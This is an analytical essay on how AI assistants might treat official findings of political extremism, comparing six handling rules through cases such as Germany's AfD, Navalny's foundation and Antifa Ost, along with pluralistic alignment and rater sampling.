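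Users can reasonably choose the tone, perspective and arguments they want to hear, but not what the courts have decided. An AfD supporter might tell the assistant to distrust all state agencies, then ask whether any court has approved surveillance of the party. The true answer is yes, but an assistant that let the user decide everything would have to deny it. An opponent of the party could likewise demand to hear that it is already banned. Users also cannot consent on behalf of other people, such as the targets of a hateful speech.

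### Human rights law as a common standard

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1966, has more than 170 member states. Two of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 19** protects the right to hold opinions and to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". States may restrict expression only by law, and only where this is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
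- **Article 20** requires states to prohibit war propaganda, as well as any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

Article 19 supports giving users both the official finding and the party's reply. It also gives an assistant a reason to treat the Moscow ruling as illegitimate, because banning a rainbow badge is not necessary for any of the permitted purposes. Article 20 gives the assistant a reason to refuse to write incitement for anyone.

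In 2012, experts brought together by the UN human rights office agreed on the Rabat threshold test for how serious speech must be before a state punishes it under Article 20. The test has six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's position, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how likely it is to cause harm soon. Meta's Oversight Board used these factors in 2021 when it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook.

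Suppose an AfD candidate asks for a speech against a planned mosque. If the speech argues about traffic and local opinion, its content alone keeps it well below the threshold. If it calls Muslims vermin and the candidate plans to give it to an angry crowd outside the building site, nearly every factor supports calling it incitement. The assistant can judge the content, but it relies on the user for information about the speaker, the audience and the likely consequences. The threshold is also deliberately high because the test was written with criminal penalties in mind. A developer can be stricter and have its assistant refuse the vermin comparison even in a private draft, as OpenAI's rules already require.

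#### Should an AI constitution cite it?

Claude's January 2026 constitution doesn't contain the term "human rights", although Anthropic's 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, regret the omission and argue that human rights law would give the document an internationally legitimate basis and a common language across countries. They would also add serious human rights harms to the seven things Claude must never do.

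Skeadas and colleagues want Anthropic to also cite the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These principles partly answer the objection that human rights treaties bind states and not companies. Under them, companies should respect human rights and provide or support remedies for people they harm, but the principles are not legally binding.

Citing the law would make answers easier to contest. A user who thinks an assistant hid a party's reply to an accusation could appeal to the right to receive information and to decades of rulings on what that right covers, which is much easier than proving that the answer was unwise.

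#### Different readings of the same text

Governments agree on the text of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights much more than on its meaning. When the United States ratified it in 1992, it made a reservation that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech protected by the American constitution. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which American law protects. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

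International bodies disagree too. The European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on full-face veils in public in 2014. Four years later, the UN Human Rights Committee found that France had violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by fining two women under the same law. Consulting international human rights law therefore wouldn't settle whether the AfD's proposed headscarf ban violates human rights.

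The covenant also includes an element of militant democracy in Article 5, which denies anyone a right to destroy the rights of others. In 1984 the Human Rights Committee relied on that article to reject a complaint from an Italian convicted of trying to revive the fascist party. An assistant guided by human rights law would therefore not automatically side with a party against the state.

These disagreements mostly concern cases in which two protected interests conflict. The standard is still useful against the worst abuses, since no serious reading of the covenant treats peaceful support for gay rights as incitement. Gabriel noted that the rights with the widest support mainly forbid things and give little guidance about what to do instead. The covenant would work much the same way here. It would bar an assistant from hiding the opposition's proposals on a dictator's behalf, but would not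 determine whether a summary of the AfD's tax policy should mention the classification.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be "pluralistic". Each leads to a different answer when a user asks whether the AfD is extremist.

#### A range of answers

An "Overton pluralistic" model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The paper calls an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or nearly everyone accepts it, and reasonable if it has inconclusive evidence or substantial public support. The assistant should simply state that the Cologne court suspended the "confirmed extremist" label, because that is a correct answer. The question of whether the party as a whole is extremist has several reasonable answers,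 including the intelligence service's and the party's own.

Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult, and the definition allows developers to add restrictions, for example for safety. If a developer used the official classification as such a restriction, the assistant would leave out the AfD's reply. The developer would then be following level 5 on the scale of deference while describing its assistant as pluralistic. If the developer went by public support alone, any claim would count as reasonable once enough people believed it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, which would also reduce the risk of false balance.

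Developers have begun to train models directly to give a range of perspectives. Earlier systems combined several models, each representing a community, and needed another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for teaching a single small model to give several perspectives.

#### Steerable answers

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user chooses. A user could ask how an AfD member would respond to the classification, then how a constitutional lawyer who favours a ban would. This suits speeches and debate practice, where the user openly wants one side.

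The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. The model may also produce a caricature, such as an AfD voter who talks only about migrants. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can react strongly to a group's name while exaggerating differences that surveys of the group do not support.

#### Answers in proportion to a population

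A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. A model matched to the May 2026 poll on banning the AfD would argue against a ban in 47 of every 100 conversations and in favor of a ban in 38. Its answers would be representative overall, but each user would get one at random without knowing that most other people heard something else, so it would be better to quote the poll.

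Sorensen and colleagues recommend this kind of model mainly for simulating populations, for example to test a survey. They acknowledge that the more popular a harmful opinion became, the more often the model would repeat it. The developer also has to choose the population. On a question about the AfD, the proportions of people holding each opinion would differ between Germany, Saxony-Anhalt and the assistant's users worldwide.

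### Approximating neutrality

None of this makes an assistant fully neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that no assistant can be, because valuing tolerance and taking the political centre are both positions, and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. Models also learn from text written and selected by people with political views. But neutrality is a matter of degree, so developers can still get closer to it. The table applies the paper's eight techniques to the question of whether the AfD is extremist.

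| Technique | What the assistant or developer would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing for only one party is biased |
| Avoidance | Explain what the intelligence service does without discussing the AfD | Frustrating, and possibly misleading |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out the views of the service, the courts, the party and its critics | Long answers and a risk of false balance |
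| Output transparency | Give a verdict and label it as one-sided | A labelled opinion can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Give every user the same answer | Ignores real differences in users' needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's own view | Reinforces what the user already believes |
| System transparency | Publish the model's known political leanings | Reveals the bias without removing it |
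| Neutrality through diversity | Leave users to choose among assistants with different views | Few people will compare several assistants |

Reasonable pluralism with uniform neutrality suits this question best, because the facts about the AfD's status are the same for a supporter in Dresden and an opponent in Boston. Reflective neutrality is the worst choice, because an assistant following it would tell supporters and opponents contradictory things about the same court decision. The paper also proposes a "political nutrition label" describing a model's leanings separately for each country and language.

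### When the raters don't resemble the voters

Many developers train models on people's ratings of answers, so the choice of raters is also a choice of values. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much this choice matters. They recruited 1,095 people online: 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who did not give a country. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then used the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings to train seven small models.

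A rater's country made no statistically significant difference to any of the five ratings, but other characteristics did. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals'. Some of these differences carried over into the models. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

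How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was 16 points when they kept only the majority's rating for each answer, and 4 when they kept only unanimous ratings. Disagreement probably contains useful information, as Ali and colleagues conclude, but keeping every rating also gave the models more training data, which may explain some of the improvement.

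#### Twenty-eight AfD supporters

Only 28 participants said they supported the AfD, about 2.6% of the total and 5.3% of those living in Germany. The party won 20.8% of the vote in the 2025 federal election. The Greens had 135 supporters in the study, or 25.7% of the German participants, but won 11.6% of the vote.

A developer who wanted an assistant to reflect German voters could weight raters by party. Each AfD supporter would have to count almost four times and each Green supporter less than half, so one AfD supporter would have about as much influence as nine Greens. But the 28 AfD supporters rated at most 140 of the study's 1,761 prompts and answers, so for at least 92% of them there was no AfD opinion to weight. Even if the 28 were a random sample of the party's voters, an estimate of those voters' average opinion could easily be off by 19 percentage points. A German sample of the same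 size would need about 109 AfD supporters to match the party's federal result, and about 230 to match its 43.8% in Saxony-Anhalt.

A representative sample would not be enough if the developer kept only the majority opinion on each answer. Each answer had about three raters. Suppose AfD supporters all judged an answer one way and everyone else judged it the other way. If a share *p* of raters support the AfD, they outvote the others on a panel of three with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. That is less than 1% of panels at the study's 5.3% and 11% at 20.8%, so majority voting would roughly halve the supporters' influence even after the developer had recruited a representative sample.

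Whether AfD supporters should have proportional influence depends on what is being judged. Their ratings are valuable for judging whether a campaign speech is good or a summary of the party's programme is fair. Neither their ratings nor those of Green supporters should affect whether the assistant says a court has suspended the label. When the question is whether a speech is toxic, the people it targets have at least as strong a claim to be heard as its supporters. The study had few of them too, with only 23 participants in the two countries describing themselves as Middle Eastern or North African.

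Ali and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives rather than supporters of different parties, and asked nothing about extremism, so their data can't show how AfD supporters would rate an answer about their party. But a developer who recruited raters the same way would end up with an assistant shaped by five times as many Greens as AfD supporters, without anyone deciding that it should be.

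### National models as a way out

If countries cannot agree, each could have its own assistant. A national model can handle the local language and law better than a global one, and its makers answer to people who live under the same constitution. Having one also makes a country less dependent on a few American and Chinese companies. A national model doesn't have to promote the government's views. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 and published its weights and training methods, so anyone can examine it or run it abroad.

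Localising a global model is a milder step. OpenAI, for example, limits localisation to language and tone unless the law requires more. How much either approach harms minorities depends on whether it changes more than language and tone.

A model can match a country's average opinion exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swapped the two figures would still correctly predict that half the country chooses A, but it would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. If the groups were Turks and Kurds and the question was whether a Kurdish party is extremist, a test of the national average would not reveal the mistake.

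Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment. They found research on steering models to a country's perspective and on matching its distribution of opinion. They found none that met their criteria for presenting the range of views within a country, which is what minorities most need a national model to do.

Many communities also span national borders. Kurds live in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and hundreds of thousands more live in Germany. Under strictly national models, members of one family living in different countries could get four or five accounts of the PKK, each close to the view of a government with its own interests in the conflict.

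Deferring to national judgments hurts dissidents most, because the government that calls them extremists may also control the national model. In a democracy, that control can pass to another party. Under an AfD government, a German national model could start describing the party's opponents as the threat. People who support deference because they trust today's officials should ask whether they would still support it under that government.

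For these reasons, a national model is much less dangerous when people can also use foreign assistants. They can then compare the answers, which is how researchers exposed the censorship in Chinese models. The danger is greatest when a government promotes its own model and blocks the others.

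## How would different rules handle the same hard cases?

A developer could choose among at least six rules for handling official findings of extremism. In early December 2026, an assistant following any of them would write most users a campaign speech for the AfD. The rules differ more on whose findings count, when to mention them, and how a court's intervention affects an answer.

### The six rules

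- **Local:** The assistant follows the judgment currently in force in the country where the user is.
- **Checklist:** It follows a judgment from any country, for users everywhere, if the judgment passes the checklist for sound judgments. It reports a doubtful judgment with attribution, and an unsound one with the reasons for distrusting it.
- **Consensus:** It follows a judgment only if the UN Security Council has listed the group, or if at least twenty states on three continents have reached the same finding. It treats every other group as if nobody had judged it.
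- **Attribution:** Whenever it describes or assesses a group, it gives every official judgment with its author, date and current status, and adopts none. It leaves these judgments out of texts that it writes on the user's behalf.
- **Content:** It ignores labels and refuses only text that promotes violence or hatred. If a user asks whether a group is extremist, it discusses the group's aims and conduct.
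- **Equal service:** It gives every party the same depth and the same help, and mentions a label only if the user asks about extremism or legal status.

Under the local, checklist and consensus rules, an assistant that "follows" a judgment uses it as its own description of the group. If a group is classified as suspected, the assistant calls it "suspected" and still helps the group's supporters. After a confirmed classification, a designation or a ban, the assistant calls the group extremist and doesn't recommend it or write campaign material for it, but still explains what the group wants.

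Under all six rules, the assistant refuses to help with violence or incitement, and the company obeys the criminal law where it does business. In the examples, the company does business in Germany and the United States but not in Russia.

The table shows which rules lead to special treatment in five cases, as of early December 2026.

| Case | Mentions the finding unasked | Answers "yes, it is extremist" | Refuses a speech |
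|---|---|---|---|
| AfD, from Germany | Local, checklist, attribution | None | None |
| AfD, from Texas | Checklist, attribution | None | None |
| Navalny's foundation, from Russia | Local, checklist, attribution | Local | Local |
| Communist Party of Germany, from Germany | All, as part of its history | Local | All, if the speech would help revive the party |
| Antifa Ost, from Texas | Local, checklist, attribution | Local | Local |

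### The AfD, from Germany and from Texas

When a user asks whether the AfD is extremist, the answers could read:

- **Local, in Germany:** "It is a suspected case of right-wing extremism."
- **Local, in Texas:** "The United States has not designated the AfD."
- **Checklist, anywhere:** "It is a suspected case of right-wing extremism, and German courts have upheld that finding. A court has suspended a stronger label."
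- **Attribution or equal service, anywhere:** "Germany's federal intelligence service treats the AfD as a suspected case of extremism, and courts have upheld this. In February 2026 a court suspended the stronger label 'confirmed extremist'. Some state offices apply that label to their own branches. The AfD says the findings are politically motivated."
- **Consensus or content, anywhere:** "The AfD competes in free elections. Its 2025 programme called for bans on minarets and on headscarves in public institutions. Critics see these as an attack on religious freedom, which the party says it respects."

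All of these answers are true, but the local one is useless to a Texan asking this question, who has probably read something about Germany and wants to know what the Germans found. The content answer has a similar gap, since it describes the party's demands without mentioning that a court has examined them and found them unconstitutional.

The attribution and equal-service rules give different results when a user asks for a summary of a party's programme. Under attribution, a summary of the AfD's tax policy includes a note about the intelligence service's classification, while one of the Social Democrats' policy doesn't. A developer could reduce this imbalance by including a line on every party's official status, even if it usually reads "no current classification". The AfD's supporters would still object that the line was added only because of their party.

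When a user asks for voting advice, an assistant following the equal service rule only compares the parties' policies with the user's priorities, so a voter who has never heard of the extremism classification won't learn about it. Under the attribution rule, the assistant mentions the classification even if the voter asked only about pensions.

### Navalny's foundation, from Russia

The local rule works badly here. It would require the assistant to tell a user in Moscow that the Anti-Corruption Foundation is extremist and to refuse to write a speech defending it, although the ruling against the group fails almost every item on the checklist.

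An assistant that ignores the ruling can do more damage to the user. The foundation isn't on any ballot, so the user asks "Should I support it?" instead of asking for voting advice. Under the content rule, the assistant might discuss the foundation's investigations and explain how to donate. Under equal service, it would do the same unless the user had asked about the foundation's legal status. Either answer could lead the user to unknowingly commit what Russia treats as a serious crime.

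The attribution rule handles this better. The assistant would say, "A Moscow court declared the foundation extremist in June 2021, after a closed hearing. Supporting it from inside Russia can lead to prosecution." Under the checklist rule, the assistant would add that outsiders have not seen all the evidence and that the case did not depend on violence.

The content and equal-service rules therefore need an exception for legal danger to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information", and a warning about legal danger seems to qualify.

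### A party that a constitutional court has banned

The Federal Constitutional Court dissolved the Communist Party of Germany in 1956. The six rules nearly agree on this case because a ban changes the facts as well as the official opinion. Under any of them, the assistant should answer "Should I vote for it?" by saying that nobody can, and that the German Communist Party is a separate, legal party. A speech to revive the banned party could break German criminal law, so the assistant refuses to write one in Germany, but it can write one for a play set in the 1950s.

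The rules still differ on whether the assistant should call the party "extremist". Under the local rule, it does so in Germany. Under the checklist rule, it would probably report the ban as doubtful, because the party might well have avoided a ban under the German court's current test. The ban does meet other standards: an independent court heard the case for years and published its reasons, and the European Commission of Human Rights rejected the party's complaint in 1957.

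Under the local rule, an assistant's answers would depend on court rulings. In Thailand, it would call the Move Forward Party extremist because a court dissolved it, even though the party won the 2023 election. It would still help candidates from the party's successor, the People's Party, unless a court dissolved that party too.

### Antifa Ost

Suppose a user in Texas wants a speech calling for the release of imprisoned Antifa Ost members. Under the local rule, the assistant refuses because the State Department has listed the group. German courts have convicted individual members, but Germany has no comparable listing, so the assistant could write the same speech for a user in Leipzig.

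Under the content rule, the assistant may argue that the prison sentences were too long, but not that the attacks were right, wherever the user lives. The rule's weakness is that text with no violent content can still help a violent group. For example, the rule would allow the assistant to write a polite letter asking for donations, because the letter contains neither violence nor hatred. In the United States, the law on material support would prohibit the company from knowingly writing that letter for the group.

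Under the consensus rule, the American listing has no effect, because Hungary and the United States are only two states. The threshold of twenty governments is harder to apply to the Kurdish separatist PKK, which is on the EU's terrorist list. The PKK easily meets it if the EU's list counts as 27 national judgments, but probably doesn't if the list counts as one. Authoritarian states can also act together. China, Russia and Iran belong to the ten-member Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members have agreed to cooperate against "terrorism, separatism and extremism". Those ten members would need only ten more governments to meet the threshold.

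### The AfD on four dates

The next table covers the question "Is the AfD extremist?" as put by a user in Germany, on four different dates, to an assistant with up-to-date information.

| Date | What had happened | Local | Checklist | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | A higher court had upheld the "suspected" classification a year earlier | "Suspected" | "Suspected" | "The federal service treats it as a suspected case. A higher court upheld this in 2024." |
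| 3 May 2025 | The service had upgraded the party the day before | "Yes" | "Suspected", plus a report of the untested upgrade | "The service upgraded it to confirmed extremist yesterday. No court has reviewed this." |
| 27 February 2026 | A Cologne court had suspended the upgrade the day before | "Suspected" | "Suspected", plus a report of the suspension | "A court suspended the upgrade yesterday. The order is open to appeal." |
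| Early December 2026 | The suspension was still in force | "Suspected", but perhaps "yes" in some states | "Suspected", plus a report of the suspension | "The upgrade remains suspended. A hearing begins in March 2027." |

Under equal service, the assistant gives the same answers as under attribution, because the user has asked. Under the consensus and content rules, its answers don't change on these dates.

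The local rule has the largest practical effect. Under it, the assistant could write a speech for an AfD candidate on 1 May 2025, but not on 3 May, and could write one again on 27 February 2026, even if the candidate's opinions had not changed.

An answer can become wrong before a court rules. The intelligence service suspended its "confirmed extremist" label after the AfD sued in May 2025, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, so an assistant that said the label was still in use would have been wrong months before the Cologne judges ruled. If a developer had missed the suspension and waited for the court, its assistant would have refused to help with AfD speeches for 300 days. The order came just before a year of campaigning in five state elections, according to Reuters' *German court grants injunction to AfD party* (2026). Had it come a few months later, some candidates would have gone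 an entire campaign without the assistant's help because of a label the service wasn't using.

The assistant has to give a classification's current status as well as its date. "On 2 May 2025 the service classified the AfD as confirmed extremist" will always be true, but anyone who reads it today without learning what happened next will draw the wrong conclusion.

If the service wins at the main hearing, it could use the label again unless a further order prevents it.

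### An assistant that cannot search

A language model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date. Without web search, it knows nothing about later rulings. Suppose three such models receive the question in December 2026:

- **Cutoff on 1 May 2025:** The model says "suspected", which is still right about the federal service.
- **Cutoff on 3 May 2025:** It says "confirmed", which is wrong.
- **Cutoff in June 2026:** It can know about the Cologne order, but not about the election in Saxony-Anhalt or the October ruling on Lower Saxony.

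The model with the oldest information does better than the one trained two days later, but only by luck.

A late cutoff doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The service had to delete its announcement of the upgrade, but many news reports about it from May 2025 are still online. A model's training data may contain far more sentences that call the AfD "confirmed extremist" than sentences that mention the suspension. Search helps only if the assistant checks the dates of the pages it finds.

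An honest answer from the second model would be: "My information ends in early May 2025, when the federal service had just raised the AfD's classification to confirmed extremist. A court may have changed this since, so it's worth checking."

Warning users that a label may have lapsed works when the assistant answers a question, but not when it refuses a request. If the assistant won't write a speech because of an old label, the user doesn't get the speech, even with the warning. A developer that chooses the local or checklist rule should therefore not let an assistant without search refuse help because of a classification. A ban by a constitutional court is safer to rely on, since the Communist Party's legal status has not changed in seventy years.

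### Where is the user?

For ordinary answers, only the local rule depends on the user's location, which is often hard to establish. In products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the assistant cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer, according to OpenAI.

Even if the assistant knew exactly where a user was, it wouldn't know which country's judgment matters to them. A German on holiday in Texas can still vote by post in a German election. A Turkish citizen in Berlin who asks about a Kurdish party may be planning to vote in Turkey. For voting advice, where someone votes is more relevant than where they are, but the assistant can't see where they vote.

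Using language as a substitute for location makes things worse for exiles. Many of Navalny's supporters left Russia and still write in Russian. An assistant that took Russian as a sign of a user in Russia would apply the Kremlin's judgment to people who fled to Vilnius. A VPN can cause the opposite mistake. Someone in Moscow who connects through Amsterdam appears to be in the Netherlands, so the assistant might leave out the warning about prosecution.

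The assistant could ask users where they live. But a dissident may have good reasons not to tell an American company, and anyone who wants the speech can claim to live in a country where the assistant would write it. For legal warnings, a simpler solution is to name the country in the warning and show it to everyone. A user in Vilnius loses nothing by reading that supporting the foundation is dangerous in Russia.

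### When two offices disagree

"The user's country" may also have more than one judgment. Lower Saxony's intelligence office upgraded the AfD's state branch on 17 February 2026, nine days before the Cologne court suspended the federal upgrade. Hallam (2026) reported in *Lower Saxony* that the office named the branch a "surveillance object of considerable import", the highest of three levels on its own scale, instead of using the federal wording. A spokesperson explained that this meant the same as "confirmed extremist". An assistant that translated the term without such an explanation would be guessing.

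The branch went to court, and the office promised to treat it only as a suspected case until the urgent proceedings ended, according to Verfassungsschutz Niedersachsen's *Verfassungsschutz gibt im Rechtsstreit Verfahrenserklärung ab* (2026). A court in Hanover sided with the office in June. On 29 October the state's highest administrative court, in Lüneburg, rejected the party's appeal. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the Lüneburg judges found enough evidence that the branch holds a racist idea of the German people based on descent. The Hanover judges had cited expressions such as "Passdeutsche" ("passport Germans"), which they said divided citizens into first and second class.

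The state and federal labels moved in opposite directions within a year. The courts were judging different organisations on different evidence, so their rulings don't contradict each other. But a developer using the local rule would have to choose which finding counts. If the state's finding counts, the assistant would refuse to write a speech for an AfD member in Hanover but would write one in Munich, where the Bavarian office treats the party as a suspected case. If only the federal finding counts, the assistant would ignore the authority whose judgment has survived a court challenge.

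The checklist rule gives a partial answer. Two courts have reviewed the Lower Saxony finding, though only in urgent proceedings, so the assistant might adopt it for the AfD's branch there but not for the national party. It would then have to work out whether an AfD member in Hanover was writing for the branch or the national party.

Attribution can make answers too long, because each of the five state labels has its own legal history. In Brandenburg, for example, the party dropped its lawsuits over the older "suspected" label, but its challenge to the 2025 upgrade was still pending when the court announced the withdrawal (Verwaltungsgericht Potsdam, 2026). A user who asks for a summary of the party's housing policy is unlikely to want five such histories. So instead of "every judgment", the assistant would in practice give the federal one, the one for the user's state if known, and a note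 that others exist.

Journalists often do this in a few words. Reuters' *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) described the AfD as "designated by security authorities as an extremist group in Saxony-Anhalt". Without "in Saxony-Anhalt", the sentence would mislead readers about the party's national status.

### When the classified party controls the classifier

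The AfD's competitors run the interior ministries, so the political scientist Schäckelhoff tested whether the labels follow the party's electoral strength. *AfD and the politics of extremism classification in Germany* compared the states' classifications between 2020 and 2026 with the AfD's vote share and with each state's location in the east or west. States where the AfD had a higher vote share were more likely to give it the strongest label. The difference between east and west disappeared once the analysis included vote share.

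We would expect this pattern if ministers were using the label against a dangerous rival, but it could also have innocent explanations. A larger branch produces more speeches and posts, and so more evidence. A branch may also become more radical as it grows. Schäckelhoff doesn't claim to have proved bias, and with only sixteen states, the pattern could depend heavily on a few of them. Lower Saxony fits it poorly, since the AfD had won just 11% at the previous state election there.

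The reverse problem would arise if the AfD took over a ministry. In June 2026 its candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, Ulrich Siegmund, accused the intelligence service of taking political direction from the ruling conservatives. He wanted the state office to return to its core work "rather than focusing on monitoring the opposition", according to Reuters' *German far-right party takes aim at domestic security services* (2026).

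In the vote on 8 December, most of the other parties planned to back a single non-partisan candidate against Siegmund, according to Reuters. But suppose the AfD won the ministry and the office withdrew its label in 2027. The rules would then produce different results:

- **Local:** The assistant stops calling the branch extremist the same day, if the state's finding counted before.
- **Checklist:** Staff have to decide whether the withdrawal is sound. The AfD could challenge the label in court, but it's hard to see who could challenge its removal.
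- **Attribution:** "The state office classified the branch as confirmed extremist in 2023. It withdrew the classification in 2027, under an AfD interior minister."
- **Equal service:** The assistant gives the same account, but only to users who ask.
- **Consensus and content:** Nothing changes.

The attributed answer is the most informative because readers can see who made each decision and judge the motives. To be fair to the AfD, the assistant should also say who applied the original label. For Lower Saxony, it could mention that the interior minister was a Social Democrat at the time of the upgrade and that judges later left the upgrade in place.

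Schäckelhoff suggests a time limit on observation, with an automatic review by a court. That would also help a developer, because an assistant could stop relying on any label that had expired. For now, the developer would have to set its own expiry date, and could face the usual accusation of bias for its choice.

### What a developer gives up under each rule

| Rule | Accuracy | Equal treatment | Resistance to abuse | Respect for democratic decisions |
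|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Fails when labels or locations are wrong | Varies by country | Very low | High, but dictators' decisions count too |
| Checklist | Good if staff keep the ratings current | Less help for groups with a sound finding against them | High, if the company rates states honestly | High for sound decisions |
| Consensus | Omits most national findings | Same help below the threshold | Good against one state, weaker against a bloc | Low |
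| Attribution | Good if current | Same help, but only some parties carry a warning | Fairly high, though unjust labels still spread | Reports decisions without enforcing them |
| Content | Depends on the model's own reading | Same test for everyone | High against governments, low against a biased developer | Very low |
| Equal service | Good when asked, otherwise incomplete | Highest | High | Reports decisions only on request |

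Under the local rule, a developer gives up a common standard to offer Germans an assistant that acts on decisions made under their own constitution. A German who believes in militant democracy can reasonably object that attribution presents a unanimous judgment of the Constitutional Court as something one body happened to find. The local rule resolves that objection, but a developer that adopts it has no principled way to refuse the Russian government the same deference.

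Under the consensus rule, a company does not have to rate governments, but users do not get most of the findings they are likely to ask about. The content rule also keeps the company out of foreign politics, but the model has to assess each party without the evidence that courts have collected. Two assistants could then reach opposite verdicts on the AfD, and neither company could point to a procedure that the party had been able to contest.

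Attribution makes answers longer, and equal service leaves some voters uninformed. A larger problem with both rules is that the assistant could help the political wing of a violent group. Suppose that in 2002 a candidate for Batasuna, the Basque party tied to the armed group ETA, had asked an assistant for a speech about housing. The speech would have promoted neither violence nor hatred, so the assistant would have written it under the attribution, content or equal service rule, unless Spanish law forbade it. Under the checklist rule, the assistant would have refused such requests after the Supreme Court banned the party in 2003. Anyone who thinks that companies should not help the political wing of a group that is killing people has a strong reason to prefer the checklist.

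That advantage would rarely matter. Of the ten official findings rated earlier, only the ban on Batasuna counted as sound, and the other nine were doubtful or unsound. Those were hard cases, so the share of sound findings may be higher overall. For those nine, the assistant would give an attributed report and help with lawful requests, much as it would under the attribution rule. To treat Batasuna differently, the developer would have to rate the courts of every country where its users live, and would sometimes get a rating wrong.
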